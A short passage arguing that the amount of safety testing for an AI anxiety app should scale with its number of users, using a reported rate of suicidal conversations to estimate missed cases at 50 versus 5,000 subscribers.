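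The amount of testing required should also depend on the number of users. At the rate of suicidal conversations OpenAI reported, an anxiety app with 50 subscribers that missed 5% of such conversations would miss about one every five years. With 5,000 subscribers, it would miss about 20 a year. So the programmer could reasonably release the app to 50 people after 60 clean tests, with a psychologist reading the conversations, but would need at least 300 clean tests before opening it to thousands.
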